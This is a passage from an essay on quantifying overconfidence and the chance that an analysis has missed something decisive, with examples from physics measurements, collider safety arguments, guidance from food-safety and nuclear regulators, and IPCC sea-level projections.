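When people have made many similar estimates and later learned the truth, their past errors are firmer evidence of how much may be missing. Physics has long records of such errors. Henrion and Fischhoff examined historical measurements and recommended values of the fundamental constants in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (1986), and found that the reported uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors.

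Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, measured the size of this bias in physics. If physicists' errors are purely random, the true value should lie more than two reported standard errors from the measured value only about 5 per cent of the time. Shlyakhter compared the earliest and most recent measurements of 340 quantities, including the masses and lifetimes of particles. He required the recent measurement to be at least four times as precise, so that he could treat it as the true value. For example, the electron mass accepted in 1990 differed from the 1961 value by 3.3 times the standard error reported in 1961.

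Between 15 and 30 per cent of the recent values lay more than two of the old standard errors from the old values. About 5 per cent lay more than four away, roughly 700 times as many as random errors would produce. Shlyakhter attributes this to systematic errors that the experimenters did not suspect. Such errors can push every reading the same way.

Forecasters did worse. Shlyakhter compared actual figures with the United Nations' 1973 population projections for 1985 and with several years of US energy projections for 1990. The 1987 energy projections were somewhat closer than the 1983 ones, as expected over a shorter period. But the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so the actual figures fell outside them about as often.

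His remedy is to treat the standard error as itself uncertain. Suppose the real spread of the errors is an unknown multiple of the stated one. Averaging over the possible multiples gives a curve whose tails fall away much more slowly than those of the normal, bell-shaped curve. Shlyakhter uses a single number, u, for how badly experts understate their errors. It is 0 if the error bars are accurate, about 1 for the physical measurements and about 3 for the forecasts. When x is 3 or more and u is at least 1, the chance that the truth lies more than x standard errors away is roughly

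e^(−x / (0.7u + 0.6))

A 95 per cent range for a physical measurement must then extend 3.8 standard errors each way instead of the usual 2. For the forecasts, the formula gives about 8 standard errors each way.

This correction can cast doubt on the sign of an answer as well as its precision. Suppose an analyst estimates a policy's net benefit at three standard errors above zero. On the normal curve, the chance that the policy does more harm than good is about 1 in 700. If errors are equally likely in both directions, the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 20 for an analyst as overconfident as the physicists were, and about 1 in 6 for one as overconfident as the forecasters.

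Even these figures may be too low. To rule out major mistakes in the old measurements, Shlyakhter excluded every case in which the old value was more than ten standard errors off, which left 114 of the 164 countries in the population data. The exclusion is sensible for a study of ordinary overconfidence, but a decisive omission is a major mistake, so he removed the cases most like it.

The same bias appears in experiments where people give ranges for quantities. According to CCSP (2008), a draft US government report on climate science, ranges that should have missed the truth 2 per cent of the time missed it between 5 and 50 per cent of the time. Slovic and colleagues also describe a test of seven internationally known engineers, who predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer,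 but none of the ranges contained it.

Researchers who know their field's record of errors can correct for it. After later work failed to confirm many results, particle physicists adopted an informal rule that a discovery must be five standard errors away from what existing theory predicts. Few fields have enough settled cases to choose such a number. In 1978, a committee reviewing a large study of US nuclear reactor safety was "certain that the error bands are understated" but could not say by how much.

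### When the argument itself may be unsound

Widening an error bar is appropriate when the estimate is roughly correct, but if the whole argument may be unsound, it is better to estimate the chance of that directly. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) ask what a reader should believe when a report gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion.

Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the report's argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen with the argument sound or with the argument unsound, and nothing else is possible. So its total probability is the sum of the two cases:

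P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is a conditional estimate. Suppose the argument looks very solid, so that a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Suppose also that the catastrophe is unlikely even if it is flawed, again one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

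or about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of this comes from the second term. If the report's authors refined their calculation and arrived at one in a trillion, the total would barely change.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) has a more extreme example. In a talk at Oxford, the physicist Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, would create a disastrous black hole. No human argument is reliable enough for anyone to take such a number as the actual risk. The number shows only that there is nothing to worry about if the argument is sound.

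To judge whether one in a thousand is a fair figure for the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues look at how often journals retract papers. The raw rate in a large biomedical database is about 6 in 100,000, but by one statistical model it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal had received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower bound, since many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. They also allow that physics may be less prone to error than more applied fields.

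They also suggest estimating P(A) by multiplying three chances: that the underlying theory is adequate, that the model built on it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. Each part has failed before. A calculation failed in 1999, when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A model failed in 1954, when a nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had neglected the effect of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. Theory failed Lord Kelvin, who put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years before anyone knew of radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. A second look could have caught the wrong units and perhaps the lithium error, but no amount of checking would have caught Kelvin's.

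Physicists assessing the safety of another accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, calculated that the chance of it producing a kind of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same matter was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had even a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere was about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the risk they had calculated. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument ignored a selection effect. The Earth's survival so far is poor evidence of safety, because observers can only find themselves on planets that survived.

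Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The experts had relied on a flawed argument for years, but correcting it strengthened their conclusion. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, so P(X|not A) matters as much as the chance of a flaw.

Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value to give P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, so they work backwards from an acceptable risk. The Large Hadron Collider could at worst kill 6.5 billion people, the world's population at the time. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, P(X), the overall probability of disaster, must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) must then be below 0.15 per cent. Anyone who relies on that argument to call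 the collider safe has to defend this number, and Ord and colleagues thought that claiming a probability so low was too bold without substantial further argument.

Doubts about an argument can lower a middling probability as easily as raise it, but they should usually raise an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any alternative is higher. For the same reason, they should lower a near-certainty. Some worry that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and the reported one in a billion should stand, the result is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the reported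 figure.

A separate argument for the same conclusion reduces the risk more than further work on the first one. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Physicists gave three arguments that the Large Hadron Collider was safe. They argued that tiny black holes would decay, that any that did not decay would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

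Flaws are often related, just as teams often think alike. Slovic and colleagues describe the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which had five emergency cooling systems. A single fire damaged all five because their electrical control cables were too close together.

### How likely an omission must be to reverse the answer

Allowing for a flawed argument barely changes a risk that is already around 10 per cent. Ord and colleagues suggest that it might turn 10 per cent into 10.001 per cent. Most policy advice does not depend on tiny probabilities, but the same correction matters a great deal when an omission could turn a benefit into a large loss.

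Let V be the value of a plan according to the analysis, compared with doing nothing. This is a conditional estimate. Let q be the chance that the analysis lacks something decisive, and L the average loss from carrying out the plan if it does. The total expected value is then

(1 − q) × V − q × L

The plan's expected value is zero when q = V / (V + L), and above that threshold the plan is expected to do more harm than good. If V is 100 and L is 300, the threshold is 100/400, or 25 per cent. The warning matters even below the threshold. With a 10 per cent chance of a decisive omission, the plan's expected value is 90 − 30 = 60, so an author who reports 100 has overstated it by two thirds.

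The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to V. It is 50 per cent when the loss would be as large as the promised gain, 10 per cent when it would be nine times as large, and 1 per cent when it would be 99 times as large. If the old house is worth £30,000 more to the family than they would pay for it, but bad ground would cost them £270,000, the threshold is 10 per cent. Their surveyor thought it "unlikely, though not very unlikely" that he had missed something decisive. If he meant a chance of 15 per cent, the purchase has an expected gain of £25,500 and an expected loss of £40,500, which is a net loss of £15,000, even though his valuation may well be right.

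This calculation leaves out the chance that the analysis has missed a factor that would make the plan much better than it looks. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of such a factor, and that it would raise the plan's value from 100 to 500. The total becomes (0.9 − q) × 100 + 50 − 300q, and the threshold rises from 25 to 35 per cent. An author who counts only bad surprises will therefore be too pessimistic. It is reasonable to assume that surprises are mostly bad for a house that looks like a bargain, since the seller may know why it is cheap, but the assumption needs a reason in each case.

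The threshold often makes a precise q unnecessary. With V at 100 and L at 300, an author who puts q between 5 and 15 per cent gets a total between 80 and 40. The plan is worth carrying out across that whole range, so more work on q would not change the decision. If the range is 10 to 40 per cent, the total is between 60 and −60, and the analysis cannot show whether the plan does good or harm.

L, the average loss from something nobody has identified, is harder to estimate. Sometimes the decision itself limits it. A family that pays cash for a house can rarely lose much more than the price, and a trial that can be stopped after a month has a smaller L than a law that is hard to repeal. Where nothing limits the loss, the threshold shrinks towards zero as L grows, and a critic could block any plan by imagining a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this objection Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang,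 Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how societies should treat warnings of disaster, replies that the objection concerns tiny probabilities, while the probabilities of disaster that people claim for AI are far from tiny. That reply works for dangers that someone has named and assessed, but nobody has claimed a probability for an unknown danger. The better reply there is the one about the pencil. Doing nothing may have unknown dangers too, so a critic should give some reason to think that acting has more.

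### Whether "something else" can have a probability

This all assumes that it makes sense to put a number, or at least a range, on q. Kaplan and Garrick left open what probability "something else" should have, and the question is still disputed.

The case against giving a number is that a catch-all has no content. An engineer estimating the chance that a bridge will fail in a flood can consider how water wears away the foundations and how often similar bridges have fallen, but "something else" has no mechanism to consider. It is also hard to update its probability on evidence, because we would need to know how likely the evidence would be if the unnamed possibility were true. The fault-tree experiments add a practical reason for doubt, since the number people give to "all other problems" depends heavily on which problems someone else listed. Rough grades like Parker and Risbey's at least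 imply less precision.

An invented number can also be mistaken for a finding. If someone writes "20 per cent" after a moment's thought, other people may use it in their calculations without knowing it was a rough guess. Giving a range reduces this danger, and analysts can carry the range through later steps with tools such as probability boxes.

Cooke (2014), in *Deep and Shallow Uncertainty in Messaging Climate Change*, complains that people often invoke "deep uncertainty" to block attempts to quantify uncertainty. They often trace the idea to Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, but Cooke thinks Knight meant subjective probability by "uncertainty" and expected a scientific way of measuring it. Cooke adds that uncertainty is hard to communicate or carry through a chain of reasoning without numbers. If one step is "fairly likely" and the next is "quite plausible", nobody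 can work out how likely it is that both hold.

Cooke is right that people can use the phrase as an excuse, but his examples come from the behaviour of ice sheets, which is a known unknown. Experts can estimate a named quantity, and others can test how well those experts did on similar questions. Neither is possible in the same way for a possibility that nobody has described.

Past failure rates can still inform the estimate for the catch-all. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills. That rate includes failures whether or not the designers had considered the cause, so using it doesn't require knowing why the next dam will fail. If the new dam resembles the old ones, the rate is a better starting point than a feeling that the design is complete. The argument for giving a number is strong in fields with a record of many comparable cases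 and weak in fields without one, such as AI strategy.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* makes the best argument for using a rough number even there. It compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Risk managers often have to derive probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements, and others contest the results. But when a choice is unavoidable, and doing nothing is one of the options, these estimates are the best available.

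The decision still depends on q even if the author declines to give a number. A minister who adopts a plan because its value is 100, and ignores the chance of an omission, has in effect set q to zero. One who accepts that L is about 300, tries to maximise expected value and still adopts the plan is acting as if q were below 25 per cent. Someone who gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outcome may not follow that rule, so we can't infer such a figure from her choice. But she still has to decide whether a decisive omission is likely enough to worry about, and a range from the author, with reasons, will help her do that. If the range includes the threshold, the author should say so, and not pick a number on one side to make the recommendation look firmer.

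## Writing the warning

Suppose an analyst at a charitable foundation writes this short recommendation. The example and all its figures are invented.

> We recommend a grant of $2 million over two years to a team that will build public tests of whether AI models hide abilities from their evaluators. We would pay $5 million for the results, so the foundation gains $3 million. We may have missed some considerations.

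The last sentence is true, but it would be just as true at the end of a recommendation to build a bridge. A simple test for an empty warning is whether it would fit every report. If it would, readers would find it in sound and flawed reports alike, so it gives them no reason to trust this one any more or less.

A warning can be long and alarming and still fail the test. "The future of AI is deeply uncertain, and our conclusions could be entirely wrong" may help someone choosing between a report on AI and one on bridges, but not a foundation that funds only AI projects and reads the same sentence in every file.

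Baruch Fischhoff, one of the psychologists who ran the fault-tree experiments, argues in *Communicating Uncertainty* (2012) that experts should tell decision makers candidly what they do and do not know. He thinks expert knowledge can even do harm if it inspires unwarranted confidence, or if experts present it so hesitantly that other people's overstated claims replace it. An empty warning can lead to either result, since some readers will skip it as a formality and others will take it as a sign that the author doesn't believe the conclusion.

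Fischhoff lists several reasons why experts don't express their doubts. Some think that numbers would suggest too much precision, some expect readers to misunderstand the numbers, some fear punishment for candour, some have never learned how to express doubt, and some think their doubts are obvious. This last reason probably explains many empty warnings, because people tend to overestimate how much of what they know is obvious to others. The foundation's analyst knows that she never spoke to anyone at an AI company, and may feel that "considerations we have missed" covers it. Fischhoff recommends asking a few people like the intended readers to paraphrase a draft, which would show her that readers can't tell from her sentence whom she failed to call.

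### What three institutions ask authors to write

The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the European Union on risks in food, has unusually strict rules about wording. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, require the authors of every assessment to report which sources of uncertainty they identified and how these affect the conclusion overall. Authors should express the combined effect of as many sources as possible as a probability. For each source that they can't include, they must write down:

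- which part of the assessment it affects, and what causes it;
- in what way it bears on the result, without any hint of the size;
- why they could not put a number on it;
- what they have assumed about it;
- what could reduce it or make it easier to quantify.

The authors must also say that their conclusion depends on those assumptions. Benford and colleagues point out that authors who state no assumption still make one, often that the source has no effect.

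The same rules forbid authors from calling an unquantified source negligible, minor, large, likely or unlikely. An author who can call a source minor must know something about its size, and should include it in the probability, at least roughly. This is a good rule because it stops authors from calling a limitation "minor" when nobody has tried to measure it. It would also rule out Parker and Risbey's grades for the risk of surprise, such as "small" and "substantial", unless the author defines each grade as a range of probabilities.

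These duties apply only to sources of uncertainty that authors have identified. Benford and colleagues conclude that authors need not mention unknown unknowns in each report, because every scientific assessment is subject to them. In effect, they apply the test for an empty warning and drop the sentence because it fails. But a report on a food made from a little-studied organism is more likely to have missed something than the tenth report on a familiar additive. Authors could tell readers about that difference, but Benford and colleagues don't ask them to in this part of the guidance.

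An operator that wants to change how it runs a nuclear plant can support its request to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission with a model of how accidents could happen and how often. The Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for uncertainty about risks that the model leaves out. Some of these omissions are known, as when the operator has not modelled earthquakes or accidents that happen while the reactor is shut down, and others are unknown.

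An operator that knows its analysis omits a risk has three options. It can add the risk to the model. It can narrow its request so that the omission no longer matters. For example, an operator with no model of fires might promise not to touch any equipment that protects against them. Or it can show that the missing risk is too small to affect the decision. Sometimes one sentence is enough, such as a statement that the plant is in the middle of a desert, where there are no avalanches. Otherwise, the operator can calculate the worst credible case, and if that is acceptable, it doesn't need a realistic estimate.

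Operators must document their grounds for dismissing a risk, and they must consider dismissed risks together as well as individually, because many small ones can add up. The commission's staff may reject a request if the grounds are too weak. The staff demand more justification as the calculated risk approaches the limit, and the least when it is about a tenth of the limit or lower.

Drouin and colleagues rely on other protections, such as safety margins, to deal with unknown omissions, and the operator doesn't have to write a warning about them. This makes sense for reactors because a thicker wall helps against many accidents that nobody has imagined. Most policy advice has no comparable protection. For example, if the project to test AI models turns out to do more harm than good, a larger grant will increase the harm.

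Open Philanthropy offers authors advice rather than rules. In *Reasoning Transparency*, Muehlhauser (2017) recommends that they open with a summary of their main conclusions, indicate which considerations matter most, and state their confidence in each major claim and their support for it. He also thinks readers want to know how the author did the research, what shortcuts the author took and what could change the author's mind. He encourages phrases that rarely appear in scientific papers, such as "Supposedly (I haven't checked)".

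In one of his own reports, Muehlhauser listed about 70 systematic reviews of insomnia treatments and thought the list was fairly complete. In a footnote, he wrote that he was 70 per cent confident he had missed fewer than five, counting only reviews that were online before a specified date and included at least a specified number of trials. Because he defined what might be missing, anyone can test his claim by repeating the search. Such a claim is much harder to make about missing arguments, because there is no clear rule for what counts as one argument.

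None of the three requires an author to estimate the chance that something unlisted would reverse the conclusion. An author who wants to include this estimate has to decide how precise to make it.

### How much precision to claim

*Representing and communicating deep uncertainty in climate-change assessments* (Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai, 2005) proposes a scale with six levels of precision. A writer starts at the most precise level and moves down until she reaches one she can defend.

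| Level | What the author gives | What she has to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Full probability distribution | The probability of every range of values | The shape of the curve, and its 5th and 95th percentiles |
| Bounds | A low and a high value | Why the truth has only about a 10 per cent chance of lying outside them |
| Order of magnitude | A rough size, such as "tens of millions" | Why other reasonable assumptions would give the same rough size |
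| Expected sign | Whether the effect is positive or negative | Why the arguments for that sign are clearly stronger, and what could reverse it |
| Ambiguous sign | The arguments for both signs | Which uncertainties could tip the balance |
| Effective ignorance | An admission that she does not know, with any weak expectations she has | Why even the best available arguments are barely plausible |

At each of the upper levels, the author asks what could prove her wrong. Before she gives a full distribution, for example, she has to ask whether any process or assumption could make the range much wider. If she can't explain why none could, she moves down a level.

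Kandlikar and colleagues apply the scale to several influences on the Earth's temperature. Scientists understood the warming effect of greenhouse gases well enough to give a full distribution. For sulphate particles, which reflect sunlight, they might manage bounds or an order of magnitude, and could at least defend the claim that the particles cool the planet. Mineral dust might warm or cool it, so the sign of its effect was probably ambiguous. The sign was also unclear for changes in rainfall during South-East Asia's rainy season, where model predictions ranged from a 5 per cent fall to a 15 per cent rise.

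The two lowest levels are easy to confuse. Effective ignorance means that nobody has a decent argument about which way something will change. If people understand a subject well and have good arguments on both sides, the sign is ambiguous, even if the outcome is unpredictable. Funding for nanotechnology is ambiguous because each step of Bostrom's deliberation ladder is a reasonable argument. If an author wrote only "we just don't know" about it, readers would miss seven arguments they could have used.

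Kandlikar and colleagues deliberately set no numerical boundary between an expected sign and an ambiguous one, because an author at this level can't defend a number. Instead, she has to set out her arguments so that readers can judge them. This is honest, but an author who wants to look decisive can still call a sign "expected" on weak grounds, and a reader in a hurry may not notice.

Kandlikar and colleagues expect critics to complain that policymakers need one consistent format, and that reports written at different levels are hard to compare. They grant that this has some merit, but answer that an admission of ignorance may be more useful than illusory precision. They also oppose attaching a separate confidence rating to a probability. If a forecaster says there is a 99 per cent chance of rain but that she has very little confidence in this, her listeners won't know what to believe.

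A conditional estimate and a chance of reversal describe different things. The first is the value of the plan if the analysis has missed nothing decisive, and the second is the chance that it has missed something decisive. A reader can combine them, unlike "99 per cent" and "very little confidence".

The author should therefore use the scale twice, once for the value of the plan and once for the chance of reversal. The two results may differ widely. The walker in the forest could have given good reasons for bounds of ten degrees, since he had read the compass carefully many times. Asking what could widen those bounds would have helped only if he had thought of the magnet. So a precise and well-defended value is not evidence that the chance of a decisive omission is low.

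### A warning in six parts

The foundation's analyst now rewrites her recommendation, starting with the conclusion. She states it as a conditional estimate, with the condition and the number in the same sentence so that it's harder to quote one without the other.

> If we haven't missed anything decisive, this grant has a net value to the foundation of about $3 million, because it costs $2 million and we would pay $5 million for the results.

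Next come the factors she left out knowingly, with the direction in which each would push the result.

> We left out three things on purpose. The team might otherwise do useful work elsewhere, which would lower the gain by at most $0.4 million. A company might publish similar tests first, which would lower it by at most $0.6 million. The project would also train junior researchers, which would raise the gain by an amount we have not estimated.

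She has worked out the worst case for the first two. Even together they leave a gain of $2 million, so they can't reverse the conclusion by themselves. She gives the direction of the third but not its size, and she doesn't call it "small", because she hasn't tried to measure it.

In the third part, she names the area where an unlisted factor is most likely and explains why.

> If we have missed something decisive, it is most likely in how AI companies respond to the tests. We assumed that the companies would use the tests as we intend, and we know of few similar cases to check this against.

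The analyst has good reason to choose this area, because other people's reactions explain several of the reversals in AI strategy. Naming it also gives the foundation's director someone to call. She should not add the law, the economy, public opinion and the team's morale just to be safe, because a list that covers everything is as uninformative as the sentence she is replacing.

The fourth part describes the search.

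> Two of us spent nine working days on this report. We read 31 papers and interviewed five people, all of whom work at non-profit organisations and none of whom train AI models. Before comparing notes, we each listed the considerations we could think of. One list had 11 items and the other had 9, with 6 in common. One of us used to work with the team's leader.

From the two lists, a reader can estimate that there are about 17 considerations in total (11 × 9 / 6). The analysts found 14, so about 3 are missing, and probably more because colleagues tend to think alike. The last sentence matters because the search may have been less open than it looks. In a report on consciousness, Muehlhauser similarly tells readers that he held his four main assumptions before he began. Otherwise they might think the research had led him to them.

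The chance of reversal comes fifth, because readers need to know about the search to judge it.

> We put the chance that a factor we missed would reverse this recommendation at 10 to 30 per cent. Of our 40 earlier grants for tests and tools, 6 did more harm than good for reasons we had not listed, 4 of them because of how other people responded. We know less about AI companies than about the groups involved in those grants, so we put the chance of a reversal through other people's responses at 10 to 20 per cent. We put the chance of any other reversal at less than 10 per cent.

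She gets the top of the range by adding the two upper limits, 20 and 10. The sum is a safe upper limit whether or not the two kinds of reversal are related. Benford and colleagues use the same rule for contaminated food. If there is less than a 10 per cent chance that a food contains over 10 milligrams of a contaminant per kilogram, and less than a 5 per cent chance that people eat over 0.2 kilograms of the food a day, then there is less than a 15 per cent chance that they take in over 2 milligrams of the contaminant a day.

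Without the record of 40 grants, she might reasonably refuse to give a range, but she would have to explain why. "We give no figure because we have no record of similar grants, and our own guesses ran from 2 to 60 per cent" shows the reader how little she knows, whereas "The risk cannot be quantified" would fit any report. Either a range or an explained refusal is better than a vague phrase. Fischhoff retells how a 1951 American intelligence report described an attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, a founder of intelligence analysis, asked the officials who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

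The analyst also has to compare her range with the threshold at which the grant stops being worthwhile. She guesses that a reversal would cost the foundation $9 million on average, made up of the $2 million grant and $7 million of harm. The threshold is then 3 / (3 + 9), or 25 per cent, which is inside her range. The expected result is a gain of $1.8 million if the chance of reversal is 10 per cent and a loss of $0.6 million if it is 30 per cent. If the first two factors she left out also cost as much as they could, the threshold falls to 2 / (2 + 9), or about 18 per cent. So she adds:

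> At the top of our range, the grant would do more harm than good on average. This analysis therefore does not show that the foundation should make it.

Finally, she states what finding would change the conclusion.

> We would advise against the grant if people who train models at two of the three largest AI companies described a likely use of the tests that would make hidden abilities harder to find. If they could not think of one, we would lower our range and recommend the grant. We have not asked them yet, and asking would take about a week.

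In the first version, the analyst advised the director to spend $2 million. The analyst then had to write down whom she hadn't asked, so in the new version she advises spending a week on interviews first.

The warning is now much longer than the recommendation, and not every report needs one this long. Muehlhauser describes a review of a malaria charity with 125 endnotes, and thinks this much transparency isn't worth it for most analysts. The nuclear commission asks for more justification near the limit, which suggests that a warning can be shorter when the estimate is far from the threshold. If the analyst had good reason to put the chance of reversal at 1 to 3 per cent, far below the threshold of 25 per cent, a few sentences would be enough. They should still include the reason, because an analyst can invent a low number as easily as a high one.

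### Two checks on whether warnings mean anything

A specific warning can still be useless. An analyst could name a different area in every report and be wrong each time. A reader would need many reports, or an experiment, rather than a single report to find out whether her warnings match the actual risk.

The first check is whether her warnings were stronger in the reports that were later overturned. Fischhoff explains two measures that help here. Calibration is whether events she gives a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. Resolution is whether events happen more often at some of her stated confidence levels than at others.

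Giving the same chance of reversal in every report is another kind of empty warning, even if the number is right, because readers can't tell which reports to distrust. Suppose two analysts each write 100 reports, and 20 of each analyst's reports turn out to have missed something decisive. The first gave a 20 per cent chance in every report, so she was perfectly calibrated but had zero resolution. The second gave a 10 per cent chance in 50 reports, of which 5 failed, and a 30 per cent chance in the other 50, of which 15 failed. She was just as well calibrated, but her readers also knew which half was three times as likely to fail.

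This check needs many reports. In a set of only 40, 2 of the 20 with mild warnings might fail, compared with 6 of the 20 with strong ones. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about 12 per cent of the time. With the second analyst's 100 reports, the figure is about 1 per cent. Few organisations have 100 reports on similar questions whose outcomes they know.

The warnings may also affect the results. A strong warning prompts people to look for mistakes, so they may find more in those reports even if the analyst chose her warnings at random. To avoid this, reviewers should examine every report equally hard and see the warnings only after they have finished. This won't help much when a strong warning stopped a plan, because nobody will learn how the plan would have turned out.

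The second check takes days instead of years. An organiser chooses a question with a known decisive factor, then gives some analysts the complete file and others a file with that factor secretly removed. If the warnings are informative, they should be stronger from analysts with the incomplete file. In the fault-tree experiments, which were similar, people who saw a pruned tree did put more under "all other problems", but far less than they should have. Analysts may well strengthen their warnings by much too little in the same way.

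The check is fair only if the removal leaves some trace, because without one even an ideal analyst would have no reason to strengthen her warning. A better file for the grant would contain interviews with evaluators and funders but none with AI companies, so an attentive analyst could notice who was missing. A third group should get a file from which the organiser has removed something unimportant of about the same length. If their warnings are just as strong, the analysts are reacting to the shorter file rather than to the important gap.

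The organiser should also look at which area each analyst names as the most likely place for an omission. With eight areas, a guess would be right one time in eight. If 5 of 20 analysts name the right area, that is twice as many as expected from guessing, but guessing would produce a score at least that high about one time in ten. The organiser also needs cases that the analysts have never read about, because anyone who recognises the question can add the missing factor from memory.

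## What happens to the warning when others use the analysis

The foundation's board members may never read their analyst's warning. If an assistant copies only "$3 million" into a table of proposed grants, the table leaves out the condition on that number and the 10 to 30 per cent chance of a reversal. A board member who sees only the table can't tell that the analyst had doubts.

Climate scientists have had this problem with sea-level forecasts for more than thirty years. Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, traced which parts of the forecasts later users kept. Several of them helped write the forecasts, so they know the history well but are partly judging their own work.

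### Sea-level forecasts without the ice

Most of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet rests on ground below sea level, and floating shelves of ice around its edges hold it in place. In 1978 John Mercer warned that warmer air and water could destroy the shelves. He added that there was no way to know whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change left rapid ice loss out of the tables of projections in its first three reports, in 1990, 1995 and 2001. Each time, it judged that Antarctica was unlikely to contribute much to sea level rise within a century.

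The panel's 2001 report contains a sentence explaining that the projected range makes no allowance for instability in the ice sheet. In 1995 the panel had acknowledged that the climate system could produce "surprises", according to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024). But anyone who took a number from the tables got a forecast that assumed the ice sheet would remain stable. Kopp and colleagues also point out that the panel treated rapid ice loss as improbable, when the difficulty was ambiguity, since nobody had a good basis for any particular probability.

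By the time of the 2007 report, new observations of the ice had surprised researchers, who couldn't explain them with existing models. The panel decided it could not assess the likelihood of faster ice flow, so it gave only the spread of the model results for sea level, without a best estimate or a likely range. In the summary for policymakers, the panel noted in the heading above these numbers that they exclude "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", and warned in the text that larger values are possible. The full chapter includes an illustrative figure of up to 17 centimetres for faster ice flow, but the panel did not add it to the totals.

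Some people called this refusal courageous, while others expected it to cause confusion because the numbers included some ice processes and left out others. Kopp and colleagues think that some users may have planned for the incomplete range alone, though they don't name any. As an example of more careful use, they cite the United Kingdom's 2009 assessment, which took the warning into account and developed its own high-end scenario for contingency planning.

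In 2013 the panel went back to giving likely ranges. To allow for the weaknesses of its models, it took the range that contained 90 per cent of the model results and called it "likely", meaning a chance of about two in three. It also warned that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could push sea level substantially higher, though it had medium confidence that this would add no more than several tenths of a metre this century.

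Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that used the 2013 numbers and had no IPCC author on the team. Four teams read the likely range as having a 90 per cent chance of containing the truth. The fifth used the IPCC's official definition of "likely", 66 to 100 per cent, and none used the meaning the IPCC authors intended. The mistake matters most at the top of the range, which the authors meant sea level to have about a one-in-six chance of exceeding. A planner who assumes a 90 per cent range will put that chance at one in 20. Parker and Risbey complained that readers couldn't tell what the IPCC's downgrades allowed for, and here most readers reversed the downgrade without noticing it.

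The warning about Antarctica fared little better. Four of the five teams tried to allow for extra ice loss, but only one gave the IPCC's warning as a reason. Kopp and colleagues conclude that most of the experts already knew about the problem from elsewhere. Such knowledge would not have helped if the danger had been less well known. Five assessments are too few to show how often users in general overlook such warnings.

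### From research to local rules

Many people adapt a sea level projection before it affects a building. Researchers publish competing projections, and the IPCC combines them. National, state or city panels adapt the results to their own coasts, officials turn those into guidance or building codes, and engineers apply the rules. Kopp and colleagues call this a boundary chain. At each stage someone simplifies, so dozens of projections with caveats become one or two heights above today's sea level.

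Tables and figures survive this process better than the surrounding text. Authors, reviewers and governments pay more attention to them when they draft and approve a report, speakers put them on slides, and the next panel can copy them whole. In 2017, for example, California's scientific advisers published a table with columns for the median, the likely range, two higher percentiles and an extreme scenario called H++. A year later, officials turned the table into guidance by drawing boxes around some of the columns. They advised planners who could tolerate some risk to use the top of the likely range, and planners who could tolerate almost none to use H++. The advisers had given H++ no probability, but it reached the planners because it had a column and a number.

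Putting a warning in a table doesn't ensure that others will repeat it. In 2013 the IPCC repeated its sentence about Antarctica in the tables of both the chapter and the summary, and four of the five regional teams still didn't cite it. In 2007 the IPCC stated the omission in a heading right above the numbers. These few cases suggest that users copy numbers and drop the words that qualify them, wherever those words appear.

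A number in a table can also look more reliable than it is. Maryland's advisers had two sets of projections, and the higher set came from a newer and more disputed model of the Antarctic ice. An early draft had tables for both. They worried that readers would miss the difference in confidence, so in the final version they gave the higher projections only in the text just below the main table. This limited the table to well-supported projections, but it made later users more likely to miss the more alarming ones.

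### The probability box

In its 2021 report, the IPCC tried to keep the disputed numbers in the tables while showing that they were disputed. It used a probability box, a band that encloses several competing probability distributions.

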